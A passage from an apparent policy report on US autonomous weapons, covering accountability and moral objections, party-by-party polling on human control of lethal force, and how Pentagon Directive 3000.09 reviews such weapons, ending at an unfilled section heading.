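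Unmanned weapons can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The danger of escalation is greatest when weapons on both sides can return fire without human approval, which leaves leaders no time to make a decision like Trump's.

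### Whether anyone would be responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons would leave a gap in responsibility. Sparrow assumes that an army fights justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. If a highly autonomous weapon deliberately attacked soldiers who had surrendered, it would be hard to blame the programmers, who may have warned the army that this could happen and could not foresee everything the weapon would learn. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose these victims, and the more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons if nobody can be held responsible for what they do.

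The usual reply is that the commander remains responsible for the decision to launch. A commander who sends a munition into a valley chooses the place, time and weapon, and should know roughly how often that weapon makes mistakes. The commander can answer for accepting that risk on behalf of the people in the valley, even without knowing which vehicle the munition will hit. The Pentagon's directive similarly places legal duties on those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon.

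This reply is convincing for today's munitions, which search for a few kinds of object in a limited area. It becomes less convincing as weapons' missions broaden and their behaviour becomes harder to predict, and Sparrow was mainly thinking about such weapons.

The reply also works better for moral blame than for criminal punishment. Prosecutors generally have to show that a commander intended an unlawful attack or acted recklessly. The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a machine cannot commit a crime. If a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, there may be no one to convict.

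Wars without autonomous weapons have the same gap. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. In the Minab case, Egypt Independent reported, an official said the failures went back years and may have involved several layers of missteps, which makes it hard to single out one culprit. The UN mission's charge of directing an attack against a civilian object is also difficult to prove if the attackers believed the school was a naval facility.

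Human rights groups put the most emphasis on the risk that no one will be held accountable. Human Rights Watch called for "prosecutions of anyone responsible for war crimes" at Minab. A joint statement from civil society groups, which Amnesty International USA published, demands criminal responsibility for those who choose to deploy AI systems "used to commit international crimes". Autonomy could widen the existing accountability gap by letting everyone involved blame a machine.

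### The moral objection

Some people would oppose letting a machine decide to kill even if it never hit the wrong target. They believe that whoever takes a life must be able to understand the gravity of the act. Software cannot, so in their view delegating the decision to it wrongs the victim.

On April 17, 2026, a group of faith leaders argued in a letter to the heads of the armed services committees that AI systems cannot grasp "the moral and spiritual gravity of ending a human life" (published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked Congress to require that a person examine each target an AI system recommends, confirm that the strike complies with the rules of war and expressly authorise it. The signers include several rabbis, a Catholic monsignor, the leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government and two members of a Buddhist initiative on AI. None leads a major denomination,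 so the letter is better evidence of agreement across religions than of broad support within any one religion.

Pope Leo XIV made the same argument with much more authority in May. He wrote in an encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, that people must not hand decisions about lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". Human Rights Watch (2026), which has long campaigned for limits on these weapons, welcomed the letter as part of years of appeals from the church.

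Vance, a Marine Corps veteran and the administration's most prominent figure on the populist right, referred to the encyclical three days after its release in a speech to Air Force Academy graduates. If future warfare is to live up to "the moral values of our ancestors", he said, "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines." The graduates applauded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Vance to USAFA Grads*. Vance also urged them to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision-makers and to use technology without submitting to it.

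Vance's words are hard to distinguish from those of many Democrats. In a press release that Axios quoted, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said that "no machine should ever be given the power to decide to kill" on its own. But Vance proposed no rule, and the Pentagon's policy still does not require a person to approve each attack. In the same speech, Vance asked the graduates to adapt to an era of "autonomous systems, AI, and cyber operations". A supporter of autonomous munitions could accept the whole speech by arguing that a person makes the decision at launch.

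Supporters of these weapons also point out that soldiers have long killed people they never saw. An artillery crew firing at a map coordinate does not consider the life of each person there, and a landmine kills without anyone making a judgment. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than a shell, they argue, refusing to use it puts a principle ahead of people's lives. This is a strong argument for anyone who judges weapons by their results. Evidence about accuracy cannot settle the disagreement, because the faith leaders would presumably answer that someone must at least decide on each attack, which an artillery officer does and an autonomous munition's commander may not.

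The faith leaders allow exceptions for emergencies and for missile defense, where delay is dangerous. The missile defense exception fits their principle when the target is an incoming missile with nobody aboard, but less well when the system can misidentify an aircraft as a missile, as Patriot did.

### Terrorists and use at home

A small autonomous weapon requires only a cheap drone, explosives and software that anyone can copy, while a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large facilities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, warned in a 2015 open letter from AI researchers that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists through the black market. By 2017, the Islamic State was dropping grenades from commercial drones, though human pilots controlled the drones by radio.

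Autonomy would let a terrorist group launch more drones than it has pilots, and jamming would not reliably stop them. American restraint would do only a little to prevent this, because much of the necessary software already has civilian uses. Governments can do more by securing their stockpiles and controlling exports. Both parties already fund defenses against small drones, and these defenses also help against drones that terrorists build themselves.

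The same open letter warned that dictators would use autonomous weapons to control their populations. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, but a ruler with enough armed machines would not need the soldiers' consent. In the United States, libertarians and populists on the right share this fear with civil libertarians on the left. In 2013 Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, spoke for nearly 13 hours to demand assurance that the president would not use drones to kill Americans on American soil who were not engaged in combat. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, joined him. The attorney general then wrote that the president had no such authority.

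In 2016, Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots this way, then reversed themselves a week later after protests. People controlled all these machines remotely, so the cases show public unease about armed robots at home but provide little evidence about autonomy.

### Conditions that several camps accept

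People who disagree about whether these weapons should exist often want similar precautions when armies use them. Realistic testing has the widest support. The Pentagon's directive requires it, the Senate committee's draft adds tests against opponents who adapt, and critics who warn of unreliable software want it too. But the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal legal institute, finds that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians.

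Limiting where and when a weapon can operate makes its mistakes less likely and less harmful. The directive already calls for such limits, and many campaigners want stricter ones, such as keeping the weapons out of towns.

A ship's crew can easily stop an autonomous gun because they are beside it. Stopping a munition that has lost its radio link is much harder. Engineers can program the munition to disarm itself after a set time or when it leaves a set area, which limits the damage but doesn't let anyone react if a school bus arrives.

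Requiring a named commander to sign for the weapon, the area and the expected risk before launch would answer part of Sparrow's objection, because investigators would know whom to question afterwards. The commander also needs enough information to judge the risk, or the signature will only identify someone to blame. The three groups behind the June letter similarly say that anyone who approves a target must have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

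The military can use records to find out whether any of this works. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies more in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" than in whether a human or a machine decides. The Senate committee's proposed database of failures and near misses would help only if someone has time to study it.

The offices that might do so have lost staff or never filled their posts. The Pentagon's civilian protection centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that it cannot investigate the Minab strike. The office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

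Some critics reject this approach. In a joint statement published by Amnesty International USA, they argue that neither technical fixes nor a "human in the loop" can currently prevent the harm from faster, AI-driven attacks, and warn that such proposals make military AI seem normal. The Minab strike gives that view some support, since people apparently approved it. But they were working from outdated records, and better records and more careful checks might well have saved the school.

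## What American voters of each party say

Most American voters agree with Vance and the faith leaders that a person should make the final decision to kill. Republicans and Democrats give almost the same answers on that principle. They differ over the weapons themselves, and much more when a question mentions Hegseth or an AI company.

### Support for a human decision

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation on March 6–8, 2026. One item stated that "decisions about using lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment" and should not be left entirely to AI. Of those surveyed, 75% agreed, 11% disagreed and 14% were not sure (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *National Tracking Poll*, 2026). The group campaigns for such rules, and its president, Brad Carson, cited public support for "mandatory human oversight of autonomous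 weapons" in the press release *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026). The published results are not split by party.

The statement sets a loose standard that the Pentagon could accept, since its directive already requires human judgment in some form. Another question asked whether policy should require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill a target, and 73% said yes. The Pentagon has no such rule. Support was almost the same for the loose standard and the strict one, which suggests that many people did not notice the difference.

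Morning Consult also asked the same people whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life in war. 57% rejected the idea and 29% accepted it. Survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given, which may explain part of the drop from 73%.

The best evidence of opinion by party comes from a poll of 1,976 adults that Morning Consult conducted on February 25 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. According to Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. Three-quarters said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, and the parties were four points apart.

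A Fox News (2026) poll found an even larger majority for human control. One Democratic and one Republican polling firm interviewed 1,001 registered voters on March 20–23 and asked whether a human should be required to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, or whether AI systems alone should be allowed to make it. Overall, 93% chose the human and 7% chose AI. At least nine in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents chose the human. The question had only two main answers, and almost nobody volunteered "don't know", whereas about one in seven people in the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll said they were not sure.

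### Comfort with the weapons

Just before that question, Fox News had described autonomous weapons as systems that use AI to choose and attack targets with little or no direct human control. Only 37% of voters were comfortable with the US military using them, and 63% were not. Among Republicans, 52% were comfortable, compared with 27% of Democrats. Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement were more comfortable than other Republicans, by 58% to 40%. Among voters who had served in the military, 45% were comfortable.

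37% of voters are comfortable with autonomous weapons and only 7% would let AI make the final decision, so at least 30% are comfortable with the weapons and also want a human to decide. Among Republicans the figure is at least 42%. Some of these people may not have noticed a conflict between their two answers. Others may believe that whoever launches the weapon has made the final decision, or may have been thinking of a ship's gun that shoots down missiles and threatens nobody.

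Republican support looks weaker when a poll offers a middle option. In the ITIF poll, 35% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. The most common choice in both parties was to research them without deploying them. Republicans preferred development by 48% to 34% when the choice was between developing the weapons to stay ahead of adversaries and banning them as too dangerous and unethical.

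Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults a broader question on March 19–23: "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%, and independents opposed it by 56% to 36%. The wording covers decision-support systems such as Maven as well as autonomous weapons, so someone could support it and still expect an officer to approve every strike. The youngest adults, born from 1997 on, opposed it by 69% to 24%, while those born before 1946 leaned in favour.

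Quinnipiac and Fox News both polled about three weeks after the strike on the school in Minab, during a war that a Republican president had started. Opinions of the war or the president may have influenced some people's answers. The gap might well be smaller in a poll taken in peacetime or under a Democratic president.

### How wording changes the answers

For more than a decade, about half of Americans have opposed autonomous weapons when asked about them without much context. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, 55% were opposed, according to the political scientist Charli Carpenter's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013). In a poll that Amnesty International USA publicised in 2019, 52% of Americans were opposed. Campaigners have used such figures to argue that the weapons offend the public conscience.

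Michael Horowitz, who later led the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its directive, tested how firm that opposition was in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). In two survey experiments, he randomly assigned Americans to read different descriptions of the weapons, so any sizeable difference in their answers should come from the descriptions. Opposition fell when the descriptions said the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. People also became more willing to develop them after reading that other countries or armed groups were doing so.

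Foreign competition seems to increase support for autonomous weapons. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competition with China. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. If other nations developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. This was apparently a follow-up question rather than a randomized experiment, so some people may have changed their answer because the second question invited them to. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that defense officials frame the race with China in much the same way as the second question.

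*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later survey experiment with a large American sample, found that attitudes also depended significantly on whether people believed autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. This implies that some opponents would change their minds if the weapons proved more accurate, though the evidence on that is still thin. An experimenter can tell people that a weapon makes fewer mistakes without being challenged, but critics would dispute the same claim from a defense secretary.

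The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs people and gives them the best arguments on each side before asking what they think, which comes closer to a real debate. In July and August 2025, it surveyed 1,202 adults about an international treaty to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 60–64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that restraint could help enemies. Even so, 74% wanted the United States to work for the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. Support was 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats.

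That seems to contradict the ITIF poll, in which only 34% of Republicans chose a ban. The most likely explanation is that an enforced treaty would also bind China and Russia, while the ITIF question asked people to choose between a ban and staying ahead of adversaries. Gallup's results fit this explanation, since many people's support for the weapons depended on what other countries did. The Maryland result is therefore weak evidence that Republicans want the United States to give up the weapons alone. It also comes from volunteers in online panels who had just studied the issue, which most voters never do.

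### Trust in the Pentagon and in AI companies

In early 2026 pollsters began asking who should set limits on AI, because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans agreed that companies have a responsibility to limit how others use their products. Support was lower on a more specific question, where 58% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans said companies should be allowed to ban uses such as autonomous weapons rather than be required to give the military full access.

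The gap was wider in a March poll for The Economist, YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026). Democrats said by 64% to 10% that AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools. Republicans said by 47% to 24% that the military should be able to use the tools any way it wants.

Data for Progress (2026) asked 1,251 likely voters whether the government should be able to compel AI companies to provide "unrestricted access" for military operations. The question mentioned the need to keep an advantage over China and Russia and the companies' objection to weapons that kill without human approval. Republicans agreed by 55% to 36%, while Democrats disagreed by 67% to 27%. The progressive advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) published the poll.

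Democrats and Republicans differed most when pollsters named the two sides. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked 1,541 registered voters on March 8–12 whether they sided with Anthropic or Hegseth. Democrats chose Anthropic by 78% to 4%, Republicans chose Hegseth by 62% to 14%, and independents chose Anthropic by 60% to 17%.

| Position | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
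|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision on lethal force | Morning Consult, February 2026 | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| The US should work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | 77% | 75% | 2 |
| The US should develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | Morning Consult, February 2026 | 16% | 35% | 19 |
| Comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons | Fox News, March 2026 | 27% | 52% | 25 |
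| The government should be able to compel unrestricted military access | Data for Progress, March 2026 | 27% | 55% | 28 |
| The military should use AI to select targets | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 20% | 56% | 36 |
| AI companies should be able to restrict military use | YouGov, March 2026 | 64% | 24% | 40 |
| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth | Change Research, March 2026 | 78% | 14% | 64 |

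These polls used different samples and methods, so small differences between the gaps mean little, but the pattern is too large to be sampling error. Many Republicans who want a human to make the final decision also sided with Hegseth. Those views are compatible, since these Republicans may think elected leaders should set the rules and a contractor should follow them. One Republican in the Change Research survey compared Anthropic to a fork maker telling customers which hand to use.

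Democrats' support for Anthropic may similarly reflect distrust of Hegseth more than trust in the company. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the ITIF poll, only 14% named AI companies as the institution they trusted most on AI decisions, and 14% named the military. The institution named most often was an independent scientific or ethics board, at 22%, while 25% were not sure whom to trust.

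Confidence in the military has also fallen. The Reagan Institute began its *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) just after the midterm elections. *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026) reports that 41% expressed a great deal of confidence in the military, down from 70% in 2018. Voters divide more by party on the Pentagon's budget than on autonomous weapons. In July, YouGov found that 65% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats supported raising defense spending to $1.14 trillion.

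### How much voters care

Politicians may not lose votes by ignoring the large majorities for human control. In the Fox News poll, 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, but nine other worries ranked higher, led by inflation at 86%. That question was about AI in general, so concern about weapons could be lower. On the day of the ITIF poll, the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, but 56% of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot.

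Part of the support for human control of weapons probably reflects a general wariness of AI. An Associated Press-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that about eight in ten Americans want AI of any kind kept under human control. People who hold that view may never have considered how human control would work for a weapon that has lost its radio link.

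None of these pollsters explained the difference between approving each attack, being able to stop one, and setting a time and area before launch. As a result, a senator who wants a person to approve every strike and a Pentagon official defending the current directive can both claim that about 80% of voters agree with them. The pollsters also didn't ask whether people would still insist on approval if it meant losing more American troops. Horowitz's results suggest that some would not.

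## How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

Pentagon policy regulates how the military designs, tests and approves each type of weapon, and mostly leaves individual strikes to commanders. The current version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets standards for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Offensive autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A loitering munition would need these approvals if its designers let it keep finding and attacking targets after losing its radio link.

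### What the directive covers and exempts

The directive applies to lethal and non-lethal weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example by laser or wire. A drone that a pilot flies into a tank over a fibre-optic cable therefore seems to be exempt, which makes sense because a person controls it until impact. The exemption for mines is harder to justify that way, because a mine explodes when something sets it off, but other policies and a treaty already restrict them. Michael Horowitz gave a similar reason for leaving out cyber weapons, telling DefenseScoop (2023) that "a number of different policies" already governed them.

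Every weapon within the directive's scope has to meet its standards for design and testing. Four groups can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft from sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at materiel, meaning equipment rather than people;
- supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again firing only at materiel;
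- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as some forms of jamming, against materiel.

A crewed aircraft counts as materiel, so the exemption for defending bases seems to cover the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly jets in 2003. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, defends the exemption by arguing that militaries have used such defenses for decades and that ordinary reviews are enough to keep them safe. The Phalanx gun's record supports that argument better than Patriot's does.

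### Taking the loitering munition through the process

A manufacturer could build the munition as a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review. It would qualify if its software could home in only on a vehicle that the operator had marked, and aborted the attack if the link failed before the operator marked one. It would still need testing and a legal review.

The directive also classes munitions that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker, once it switches on, will detect only targets an operator selected. For example, a crew that knows where a tank formation is parked behind a hill could send the munition there with the seeker off until it arrives. The seeker then does much the same job as it would in a wider search. The legal category depends on how confident the crew is about what the seeker will find,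 but the directive sets no threshold for that confidence.

A munition that keeps searching the valley for any armoured vehicle after it is jammed has an autonomous mode and fits none of the exemptions, so it has to pass both senior reviews. The first comes before formal development, which for smaller programs begins after a preliminary design review. Horowitz stresses that the directive does not limit research, prototypes and early experiments, which come before that point.

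The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. All three officials in each review must approve the weapon. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises them.

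| What the officials check | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and tactics allow it |
| Risk of attacking the wrong thing | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Safety features work, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
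| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance against a resisting enemy and shown that engineers can quickly correct the software |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The munition should satisfy the rule on time and area if its crew can set a search area and a time limit, and if it breaks off the attack when it reaches either limit. The reviewers would also want to know how the software chooses among the vehicles it detects and how it handles civilian vehicles such as buses. By the second review, the program would need test results, including results from tests in which the other side jams the munition and puts out decoys.

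The testing rules call for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", repeated tests against hacking, and monitoring after the weapon enters service. The Department of Defense defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and says this does not mean the lowest possible risk. The directive gives no number for an acceptable level. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

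Both reviews apply to a weapon that the Pentagon will develop and then field, so a company that already sells a finished munition might face only the second. Calling the munition a prototype would not exempt it from that review, because any move into operational use counts as fielding under the directive, however the military bought it.

Approval applies to the weapon as officials reviewed it. Suppose a year later engineers retrain the munition to attack truck-mounted rocket launchers, and commanders want to use it in a city. If the new targets, setting or algorithms differ substantially from what officials approved, the munition has to go through both reviews again. Smaller software changes need tests to confirm that critical safety features still work.

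In urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any one of the four officials who conduct it. The waiver clause does not cover the testing rules or the services' separate duty to conduct a legal review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) said explicitly that a waiver could not remove the requirement for legal review. The 2023 version dropped that sentence, so the protection now depends on reading two parts of the directive together.

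### Why it neither bans the weapons nor requires approval of each strike

The directive does not list any forbidden weapons. Three officials could, in principle, approve an autonomous weapon that attacks people if it passed the tests and the legal review. Horowitz thinks they would find such a weapon much harder to approve than one that attacks ships or aircraft, because software would have to determine whether a particular person was a lawful target. He also expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight because it would encounter so many different things on the ground.

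The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the Pentagon's directive. Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 version, says the omission was deliberate. He describes a future air-to-air missile that flies into an area without communications, switches on its seeker and picks out an enemy aircraft. No one could call it back. In his view, the commander who authorised the use of force and the operator who launched the missile both exercised human judgment.

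The same reasoning would cover a commander who sends the munition into the valley. But that commander has judged an area and a type of target, and may know much less about what is there than a pilot knows about a patch of sky in wartime. Under the directive, the reviewers decide how much knowledge is enough. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government defended this flexibility on the grounds that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every weapon and setting.

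Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz writes, many people inside the Pentagon also misread the policy, believing that it prohibited autonomous weapons, while some advocacy groups thought the department was stockpiling them. He now wants officials to stop using the "loop" terms and talk about human responsibility for the use of force. That wording would describe the policy more accurately but make it easier to overlook the difference between approving a strike and approving a search area.

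### How it survived three administrations

The first Trump administration's 2017 amendment only updated official titles and references. The Biden administration replaced the Obama administration's text in January 2023, partly because directives come up for review every ten years. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's announcement, stated that the directive's core was unchanged and cited advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment as reasons for the update.

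Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 original, called the revision the directive's first major update. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart, ethical principles for AI and a working group. These additions imposed few new limits but turned a vague review into a procedure that a program manager could follow.

Some smaller changes matter more for particular weapons. The 2012 version required an attack to stay within the commander's intended timeframe, and the 2023 version required it to stay within the intended geographic area as well. It also created the exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and extended the exemption for defending bases to weapons located elsewhere and connected by a network.

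The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that a weapon that lost communications, for example through jamming, would not select new targets by itself. The 2023 version drops that requirement and instead limits the exemption from senior review to weapons with no autonomous mode, so a munition that would keep searching for targets still goes to review. The practical result is probably much the same, since officials could also approve exceptions under the old version.

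### President Trump's order for a rewrite

The White House memorandum of June 5, 2026, which ordered the rewrite, blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". It requires the rewrite to ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not mention the senior review, the exemptions or the standard of human judgment, so Hegseth could keep or change any of them.

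The new directive also has to fit the memorandum's general policy, which requires the military to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires its AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a munition that has lost its radio link. Read literally, the policy would be stricter than the present directive, though it seems unlikely that the White House meant to rule out the weapons the Pentagon most wants.

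Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, treats the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious approach to AI. According to the introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. These readings are compatible, but the rewritten directive will be better evidence than the memorandum.

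The 90-day deadline was September 3. As of early December, the Pentagon had apparently not released an updated directive or a draft. The update may be late, or Hegseth may have signed one that the department has not published. The 2023 directive stays in force until a new one replaces it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same date, so some of the guidance may never become public.

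The order requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. Bondar and Mande write in their CSIS paper that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, but the Pentagon already had to review its directives every ten years. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. Annual reviews would help keep the policy current, but they would also give each defense secretary a yearly opportunity to loosen the rules.

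Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed of the rewrite in a June 12 letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians in host countries. An adversary might even trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack to get the host country to close its bases or airspace to the United States. A senator who cares mainly about military power would have reason to take that argument seriously.

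Gallego also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers to his letter by June 26, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He had heard nothing when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Recent defense acts require reports on changes to the directive, the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and waivers. When the directive changes, the defense secretary must also explain the reasons to the defense committees, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Hegseth has signed a new version, the committees should therefore know about it within a month, even if the public does not. None of the reporting requirements specifically covers a decision to classify a weapon as semi-autonomous,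 which keeps it out of the senior review. The directive calls for program officials to document that decision. Congress could ask for those records, which might reveal more about how the policy works than a list of approved weapons would.

### Is the review too slow?

Supporters of faster fielding worry about how long it takes three busy officials to approve a weapon twice. The delay would be worst for software that changes often. If an enemy learns to fool the munition with a new decoy, engineers may need to retrain it within weeks, and someone must then decide whether it is still the weapon the officials approved. The Pentagon has apparently not published how long these reviews take, so it is hard to tell how serious the delay is.

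Horowitz replies that the review is a "simple checklist" based on rules that weapons already have to meet. He blames much of the delay on officials who wrongly believe that the directive bans autonomous weapons or regulates experiments. He is defending his own office's work, and realistic testing takes time even if the checklist is short. But the directive does let officials save time by approving a weapon broadly enough to cover the updates they expect, and the deputy secretary can grant a waiver in an emergency. If testing causes most of the delay, shortening the checklist would save little time, and adding testers would save more.

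### Is it too secret, vague and easy to change?

Other critics doubt the review restrains anyone. Human Rights Watch cites a Congressional Research Service finding that in 2019, seven years after the senior review began, no weapon was known to have gone through it. A Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons when asked in January 2023 whether any had gone through it, and a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) the same answer that September. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review is strict, lenient or hardly ever used.

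The Pentagon has a good reason to hide how a weapon selects its targets, since an enemy could use that information to build better decoys. That reason is much weaker for basic statistics, because an enemy would learn very little from how many weapons the Pentagon reviewed each year and how many it rejected or sent back.

The Arms Control Association points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined. Defenders of the phrase can fairly answer that no single rule would suit both a ship's gun and a munition searching a valley. The Pentagon could still write separate rules for different kinds of weapons, such as limits on how long and how widely a munition may search after it loses its communications link. It may already set such limits in secret for particular weapons, but critics cannot check.

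The policy is also easy to change, because a deputy secretary can sign a replacement and the law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress only afterward. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he saw room for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. Several bills introduced in 2026 would write parts of the review into law.

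### Who does the testing

The safeguards depend on people who can run difficult tests and report bad results. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge, independently of the military services, whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the directive, this office oversees test standards for autonomous weapons, approves test plans for major programs and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards.

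The administration's proposed two-thirds budget cut for fiscal 2027 would follow an earlier reduction. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. Any independent check on other people's tests is likely to duplicate some work, and it is most useful when the service that wants the weapon is in a hurry to field it.

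The office might not oversee testing of a cheap loitering munition, because it approves test plans only for major programs and others that officials designate for its oversight. The service buying the munition would then run the tests itself. The munition would have to meet the same written standards, but fewer outsiders would see the results.

The president's memorandum calls for more testing in some respects. It ordered officials to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days and asked for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Other safeguards are behind schedule. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a summary of a Government Accountability Office audit on the blog Bureaucracy Times, reports that nearly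 half of that plan is unfinished. The main council coordinating the work also went months without meeting. With fewer independent testers, the three officials who approve a weapon will have to rely more on evidence from the program seeking to field it.

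## What meaningful human control requires

Many states and campaigners find the Pentagon's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", too loose and want "meaningful human control" instead. A politician can endorse either phrase without saying what a person must know or do before a weapon kills someone. Several groups have tried to specify this, but they disagree mainly about whether a person must decide on each attack and whether someone must be able to stop the weapon after launch.

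### Where the phrase came from

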